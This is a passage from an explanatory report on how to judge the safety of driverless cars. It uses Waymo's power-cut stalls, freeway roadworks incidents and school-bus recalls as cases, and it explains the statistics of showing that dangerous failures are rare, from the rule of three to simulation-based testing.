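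The same power cut darkened the traffic signals, contributed to the traffic jams, and hit Waymo's own facilities. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that it also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo attributes the stalled cars to the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections.

### Waymo's remedies and its critics

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now alerts staff, so they can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and means they send fewer questions. The confirmation checks dated from the early days of the service, and the company says it is adapting them to its present scale. It has also told the city that it now ranks operational problems by priority and keeps a line open for large-scale events.

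Reducing the number of questions is a better remedy than adding staff. If marking the affected region brought the cars in the example back to one question every 30 minutes, the original 70 agents would be enough. But both changes to how requests are handled apply only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake would raise different questions, about rubble, damaged roads and crowds, and many cars would send them at the same time.

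Waymo defends the design by saying that the car always does the driving and that human advice is an additional safeguard. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found in 2025 that the company's remote assistance followed the industry's best-practice guide. McNamara adds that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and that over 127 million miles the cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The crash figures are good evidence about how the cars drive, but they don't include incidents without a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

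Koopman told Fortune that the power cut had exposed an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thinks Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, which by the company's own timeline was almost an hour before it did. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the surge did not pass by itself, but a rule set in advance would have spared staff the decision. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman also asked what criteria a company should use for suspending operations. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

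Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Tying permits to fleet size makes sense, because a check that is harmless in a fleet of 50 cars can block a city when the fleet has 800. Backup staff would help with a surge of questions from the cars, but not if the disaster also cut the connection to them.

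In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis waiting for help were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Under the standard classification of automated vehicles, level 4 cars must be able to reach that condition by themselves, while level 3 cars may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3. He has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

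McNamara writes in his letter that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can drive on and find a suitable place to pull over. But in San Francisco, cars waiting for an answer from remote assistance stayed where they were, so a slow answer may have been worse than a broken connection. Waymo could set a time limit, after which the car would treat the lack of an answer as a lost connection and clear the junction. This would work best before the surrounding streets filled up and left the car nowhere to go.

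California has passed a law that addresses some of the consequences. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), from July 2028 companies must notify local governments of systemwide failures and provide local technicians to deal with incidents. They may also face penalties for blocking emergency operations. During San Francisco's power cut, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and technicians would have had to reach many of them through the same jammed streets as the ambulance.

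## How much testing would show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails dangerously is to run it and count the failures. If they are rare, even a long test may end without one. A test with no failures limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of a dangerous failure in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is:

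(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies equally to miles and demands. The 3 becomes 4.7 if one failure occurs during the test, and 6.3 if two occur.

For 99% confidence and no failures, the 3 becomes 4.6. In Littlewood's example, a protection system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, which supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence. The same test supports a claim of half that rate with 90% confidence, so a claimed rate means little without its confidence level.

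Daniels and Tudor argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that software rarely has the same chance of failing each time it runs. For example, a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run will work 65,535 times and then fail. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that any copy will run for two hours.

Supporters of these statistics reply that nobody knows when the input that triggers a fault will arrive, so probability is still the right way to describe its timing. This reply is usually fair for a fleet of cars, because streets supply varied inputs. It is weaker for faults that depend on the date or on how long the software has been running, because these faults may affect every car at once.

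### A billion hours and 100 million miles

Aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target is not excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems that could each fail.

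By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per billion hours on average takes 3 billion hours of testing without one, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

Road deaths are more common per hour of travel, so the required testing is closer to feasible. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 272 million miles (438 million km) without a death. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the first half of the year is usually safer than the second, so the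 full-year rate is the better benchmark.

The classic calculation for cars is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the research organisation RAND. They started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph (40 km/h):

| What the company wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
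| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The last two figures are much larger because the company would have to observe about a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. The mileage figures still hold, but fleets are now much larger than 100 cars.

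### Why other evidence does not fill the gap

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence could replace the missing hours of testing and concluded that it could not. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

One option is for engineers to test a program, repair each fault they find, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault alone. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last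 fault they would have to remove ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that each repair improves a program less than the one before, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and those that remain cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run.

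Faster testing helps only if the system normally works slowly. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so Butler and Finelli saw little room to speed it up. They also considered a program that receives one input a minute. Even if engineers tested it a thousand times faster than that, finding the last fault would take decades.

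A developer's good record is also weak evidence. If a company's methods have met the target in all n of its earlier projects, and an assessor knows nothing else about them, the probability that the next project will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, this is 21/22, so the next system still has a 4.5% chance of missing the target. Few companies could even show that they had succeeded 20 times.

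Redundant programs do not solve this problem either, because testing cannot confirm that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out that if two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must already have put the chance at 46% before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the assessor's initial belief in the design.

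Combining several kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini found no combination that could support a claim close to one failure in a billion hours.

These systems may still be safe. Littlewood cites an estimate that aircraft software causes an accident about once in 10 million hours per system, which is very good, but this figure came from years of service and nobody could have demonstrated it beforehand. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini write that their basic message is still valid and deny that they ever set a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The level of reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do.

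### What Waymo's record establishes

Robotaxi companies can now collect evidence on a scale that was out of reach in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without anyone at the wheel. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and percentages:

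| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Even for serious injuries, where the count is only three, the true reduction is very likely between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right.

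The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these a human driver may have run into the back of a robotaxi. The published totals do not show how often needless braking contributed, so they cannot be used to estimate how many accidents the safety layers cause.

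There is much less evidence on deaths. If there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.10 per 100 million miles, equal to the national rate for 2025. A single death raises the limit to 1.75. In January 2025, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo car and other vehicles waiting at a junction in San Francisco, and one person died. The robotaxi did nothing wrong, but the death counts in this comparison because the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to reach a conclusion about deaths.

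Waymo may fairly soon have driven enough miles to show that its death rate is below the national one. If its true rate is 80% lower, about 570 million miles would give it a nearly 90% chance of showing with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) put its total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so it drove roughly 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, it would reach 570 million around the end of 2027, but if its true rate is only 20% lower, showing a difference would take half a century.

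### Choosing the right human drivers to compare with

Human crash data are poor, which makes comparisons with human drivers less reliable. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage or injury, but people often don't report their crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the benchmark to allow for this. The correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

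Comparisons of crash rates can also mix up units. The United States has about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first makes robotaxis look much more dangerous than they are.

Location matters even more, because crashes are more frequent in dense city centres. Waymo leaves motorways out of the benchmark and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes how far people drive at each hour. Its cities also have almost no snow.

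Average crash rates for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how far they drive.

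The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that over about 50 million miles, Waymo had crashes that people would normally report to the police at a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles.

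Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure. Its rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so slower roads may account for some of the difference in severity.

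Waymo's 64 driverless crashes in 50 million miles are enough to put its crash rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 4.06. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that a few dozen robotaxi crashes are too few to compare with 24 million human ones. That is mistaken, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, and the range above already reflects it. The comparison's weak points are the benchmark and the judgements about which crashes to count.

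Waymo's results also don't measure the safety of its competitors, which do not have to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at junctions. This works for every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show how often a company's vehicles crash.

### Software that changes during the count

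The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Daniels and Tudor argue that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested, and that testing must start over after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the old data.

Waymo adds up miles from all its software versions. It defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, where studies often combine data on emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring how many injuries robotaxis have prevented so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

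If Waymo released a major update every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo, at its average rate, about 11. A month would be long enough to show that a new version was still better than human drivers at avoiding injuries. But a month without deaths would only give an upper limit of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the national rate.

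The long record is reassuring about frequent kinds of crash. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% in a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and it is 82% now, although the software has changed many times and the service has spread to new cities. Updates that made the cars much worse at ordinary driving would have noticeably raised the injury rate. But a single update could make a rare, deadly mistake more likely without noticeably changing that rate.

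Waymo relies on other evidence before each release, including simulation and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The methods below are attempts to use such evidence to show that dangerous failures are rare enough.

### Starting with justified confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use their confidence in a system's design without claiming more than they know. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and Zhao, Strigini and colleagues later applied it to self-driving cars.

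Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than a tenth of the target". The assessor then uses the prior that fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

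Let p be the target, ε the lower rate in the assessor's statement, and θ the confidence in it. In the worst case, all the favourable belief sits exactly at ε and all the doubt sits just above p, where the system is too dangerous but a clean test is still as likely as possible. After n units without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the target has been met is then at least:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

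The table shows how much failure-free operation raises this to 95% if ε is a tenth of p:

| Initial confidence | Miles, for 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | Hours, for one failure per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 157 million | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 75 million | 830 million |
| 94% | 19 million | 210 million |

Well-founded confidence before testing could greatly reduce the test driving needed to show that road deaths are rare enough. It does not help enough with the aviation target, because even an assessor who begins with 94% confidence needs 210 million hours of testing, or about 24,000 years, to gain the last percentage point.

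The method makes conservative assumptions only about what the assessor does not specify. If the initial 90% confidence is too high, the final 95% is too. The initial confidence has to come from evidence other than the test itself, such as proofs, the record of a similar earlier version, or a monitor simple enough to be free of faults.

### Making rare events common

Engineers can also simulate driving, which is cheaper than road testing and puts nobody at risk. Plain simulation still needs an enormous number of runs, because nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference.

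Let P be the probability of a run under normal conditions and Q its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate from N runs is:

probability of failure ≈ (1/N) × the sum of P/Q over all runs that end in failure

The ratio P/Q is the run's weight, so a run that the engineers made a thousand times more frequent counts a thousandth as much.

Suppose a simulated car crashes only if a pedestrian steps out suddenly, which happens on one trip in 10,000, and the road is slippery, which happens independently on one trip in 100. The probability of a crash is then one in a million per trip. Engineers would need about 130 million ordinary runs to estimate that probability to within about 9%.

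If they make both events happen on half of the trips, a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of:

(1/10,000)/(1/2) × (1/100)/(1/2) = 0.000004

About 100 of 400 runs will end in a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000004 / 400, or one in a million. This gives the same accuracy with over 300,000 times fewer runs.

This works so well because the engineers knew what causes the crash. Suppose the car also crashes in a certain kind of glare, which occurs on two trips in a million, and the engineers left its frequency unchanged. The glare would almost certainly not appear in 400 runs. They would report a probability of one in a million with a small margin of error, when the correct figure is three in a million.

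### Letting software look for the danger

If engineers don't know which conditions are dangerous, a program can search for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applies this method to a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. At each step of a simulated flight, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or an unexpected turn by the other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a near collision and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance it uses.

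The algorithm therefore searches for the most likely way to fail. A near collision that needs three independent disturbances, each with a probability of one in 100, has a probability of one in a million. If the algorithm finds another that needs only one disturbance with a probability of one in 100,000, it selects that one. This gives engineers a realistic failure to study and fix, but not the total probability of failure, because there may be thousands of other ways to fail that are individually less likely. If the search finds no failures, it may have looked in the wrong places.

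Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulation, the surrounding vehicles normally behave like recorded human drivers. A trained program decides when and how often one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The simulation weights the results to correct for these added maneuvers, so it can still calculate the crash rate in normal traffic.

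Such a program is hard to train because critical moments are rare and most of the training data is uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the critical ones, so they call the method "dense". They also tested a real car on test tracks, adding virtual traffic to what its software perceived. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At 100,000 times faster, 272 million miles of testing would shrink to fewer than 3,000.

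The speed-up depends on a model of how often human drivers behave in each way. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, crashes that involve cut-ins get half the weight they should. More runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Failures that have not happened yet may also be predictable from how close the system has come to them. Traffic engineers make such predictions from near misses. They measure the smallest gap in each encounter between vehicles, fit a curve to the narrowest of these gaps, and extend the curve to a gap of zero, which is a collision.

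Jones, Tong and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A developer might test a few thousand questions before release, but users will ask many millions, and one of them may draw out a dangerous answer. For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability that the model gives such an answer. They can often calculate this probability from the model itself, even when the probability is far too small for the answer to appear in testing.

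They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. When they transform each probability p into −log(−log p), the upper tail falls close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which they can extend to larger numbers of questions. Along this line, −log p for the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold.

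For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing the dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, it reaches 4, then 2.7, then 1.8. The riskiest of a million questions would then have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or nearly 2%, even though the developer has never seen the dangerous answer.

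Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against samples up to a thousand times larger than the original ones, and the forecasts generally held up well. This is an advance on waiting for failures, but it requires that users' questions resemble the test questions and that the straight-line trend continue beyond the tested range. Predicting crashes from near misses on the road relies on the same kind of assumption. Close passes may teach engineers a lot about sideswipes, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit one without any earlier near misses.

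### What the simulator leaves out

Simulations estimate the probability of failure only in the simulator's model of the world, which can leave out whole types of failure. *TeraSim* (2025) simulated about 6,000 test drives in realistic traffic and found that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulation gave the software the correct positions of all surrounding objects and the correct state of the traffic lights, so the result covers planning mistakes but not crashes in which the car fails to see something.

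That is a sensible way to test a planner, and the result is misleading only if someone mistakes it for the crash rate of the whole car. A better planner might pass millions of such drives and still be dangerous on a real street.

Waymo's work on fatal crashes has a similar gap, because it covers only crashes between human drivers. Waymo reconstructed deadly collisions in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of the human drivers. The car avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that robotaxis can prevent deaths that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal the kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would have, such as driving on with someone trapped underneath.

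The program that decides whether a simulated run has failed may also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts had shifted to the equipment and the checking. In an example from Littlewood, an assessor's confidence in a program falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after more than 17,000 tests without a failure, because the assessor begins to suspect that the checker is missing failures.

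Engineers can compare a simulator with real driving and correct it where the two disagree. This works for frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, because a fleet soon records thousands of them. But there is little or no real data on the rarest events, which simulation was supposed to cover in place of road testing.

The real failure rate is the sum of two parts, one from causes that the simulator represents correctly and one from everything else. Simulation can estimate the first part very precisely but gives no information about the second. To show by driving alone that causes missing from the simulator lead to fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company still needs 300 million real miles without such a death.

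## Why do new kinds of failure appear after a long good record?

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025. In April 2026 they began driving into roadworks on freeways, a failure the company had not reported before. A record that long shows that failures are rare in common situations, but it shows little about situations the cars have hardly ever met.

### Many kinds of rare situation

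Hazardous situations on the road probably have a heavy-tailed distribution. A few kinds, such as a car braking suddenly ahead, are common. A huge number of others are each very rare, but together they make up much of the risk that remains once engineers have dealt with the common ones.

Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many of these rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include both of these scenes, since even a hundred ordinary features can be combined in threes in 161,700 ways.

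The number of kinds determines how much testing can achieve. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that each meet one dangerous surprise every million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles, and engineers fix every problem they see:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once every 100 million miles | Once every 100 billion miles |
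| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1% of them |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

The second car is hardly any safer after a thousand fixes. The heavy tail is still partly a hypothesis, because nobody has a full list of the kinds of situation a car can meet, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slides. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that the extremes of driving behaviour follow a power law, which is a heavy-tailed curve. But their finding is about how extreme a manoeuvre can get and doesn't show how many kinds of situation exist.

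Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events, rather than the shape of the tail, because it leaves a network almost nothing to learn from. In perception, ordinary examples can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Training adjusts a network's weights in a direction estimated from samples of data. If only one sample in a million is useful, then under Liu and Feng's assumptions the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the calculation used only the useful samples. The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events.

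Liu and Feng are right that a network struggles to learn from an event that almost never appears in its training data, whatever the other events are. But the number of kinds of event still matters for predicting how much a car will improve with more testing and fixing. Koopman's two cars encounter surprises equally often, but the test helps only the car with fewer kinds of surprise.

A new situation does not have to cause a failure. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours and then cope with many things they have never seen. Liu and Feng hope that models with broader knowledge and better reasoning will do the same. Koopman doubts that such models will solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

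### Estimating the chance of something new

A company cannot count the kinds of failure it has never seen, but it can estimate how likely the next failure is to be one of them. Alan Turing devised the method for wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events recorded

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 failures, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 40/1,000, or 4%.

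If we remove one of the 1,000 failures from the record, its kind will be missing from the other 999 only if that kind appeared exactly once. This is true of 40 of the 1,000 failures, so the next failure should be of a new kind about 4% of the time.

The estimate differs sharply between Koopman's two cars, so a company could tell from its own records which one it has. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear only once in the test, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the chance is about 99%.

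The estimate assumes that the next failure comes from the same roads and software as the recorded ones. A record from city streets cannot show how likely something new is on a freeway. The estimate also depends on how engineers define a kind. If they distinguish ramp closures from lane closures and cones from barriers, instead of treating all roadworks as one kind, many more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

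### Why each fix helps less than the last

Suppose a car has three groups of possible failures. Ten kinds each occur once every 100,000 miles, 1,000 kinds occur once every 100 million miles, and 100,000 kinds occur once every 100 billion miles. Engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears. These figures are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Miles driven | Failures per million miles still to be expected |
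|---|---|
| 0 | 111 |
| 1 million | 10.9 |
| 10 million | 10.0 |
| 100 million | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.99 |
| 10 billion | 0.90 |

The first million miles of testing remove 90% of the risk. After a billion miles, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 100,000 rarest kinds of failure, and another nine billion miles reduce it by less than a tenth. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may therefore never make a car acceptably safe.

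In this example, every failure is of a new kind because the engineers have already removed all the old kinds. So new kinds of failure after a long good record can be a sign that the fixes work. A failure of an old kind would be more worrying, since it would mean that a fix had not worked.

A growing fleet also encounters rare situations more often, even if each car gets safer. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles situation about every five years, and a fleet five times as large would encounter it about every year.

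### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

The sequence below comes mainly from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and from Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*:

- November 2025: Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.
- 11 and 19 April 2026: in six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures.
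- 18 May: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- 8 June: Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver.
- 25 June: Waymo began to return to freeways with new software. (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* dates the return to July.)
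- 5 November: three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.
- 6 November: a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them.
- 11 November: California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other market as well.

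The DMV called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering roadworks where people were working. It said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo replied that the recent encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

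Waymo's low crash rate could not have helped much to predict this. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not add to the crash rate. Most of the long record also came from city streets, and the freeway service was only five months old when the first recorded event happened.

In its filing, Waymo attributed the May events to the cars failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it might be in roadworks. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in roadworks. If there were no roadworks at the traffic break on 6 November, that part of the fix would not have applied.

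### School buses after the fix

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. By the company's account, this had not happened before that release, so Waymo's earlier driving record contained no sign of it.

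Both recalls involved a conflict between two sensible rules. In one, the car had to avoid hazards on the freeway but also stay out of closed lanes, and in the other it had to avoid blocking a bus but also wait for children. Each rule works well alone, and engineers could test it thousands of times without testing a case where it conflicts with the other.

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and in December reported the recall of 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. Austin's school district had recorded 24 by mid-January, the last four on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless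 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the software fix for Waymo school bus incidents was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix was complete. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

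This majority is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents and their dates. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and incidents continued for at least two months afterwards. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the four months after it. More than half would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from five to three. The fix would have partly worked, but a recall is supposed to repair the fault completely.

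Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is encouraging, although schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation. The company also says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better than human drivers (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*).

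According to Austin's police, about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. But one person meets far fewer school buses than a whole fleet does, so the figure is weak evidence on whether people learn faster than Waymo.

### New failures or old ones?

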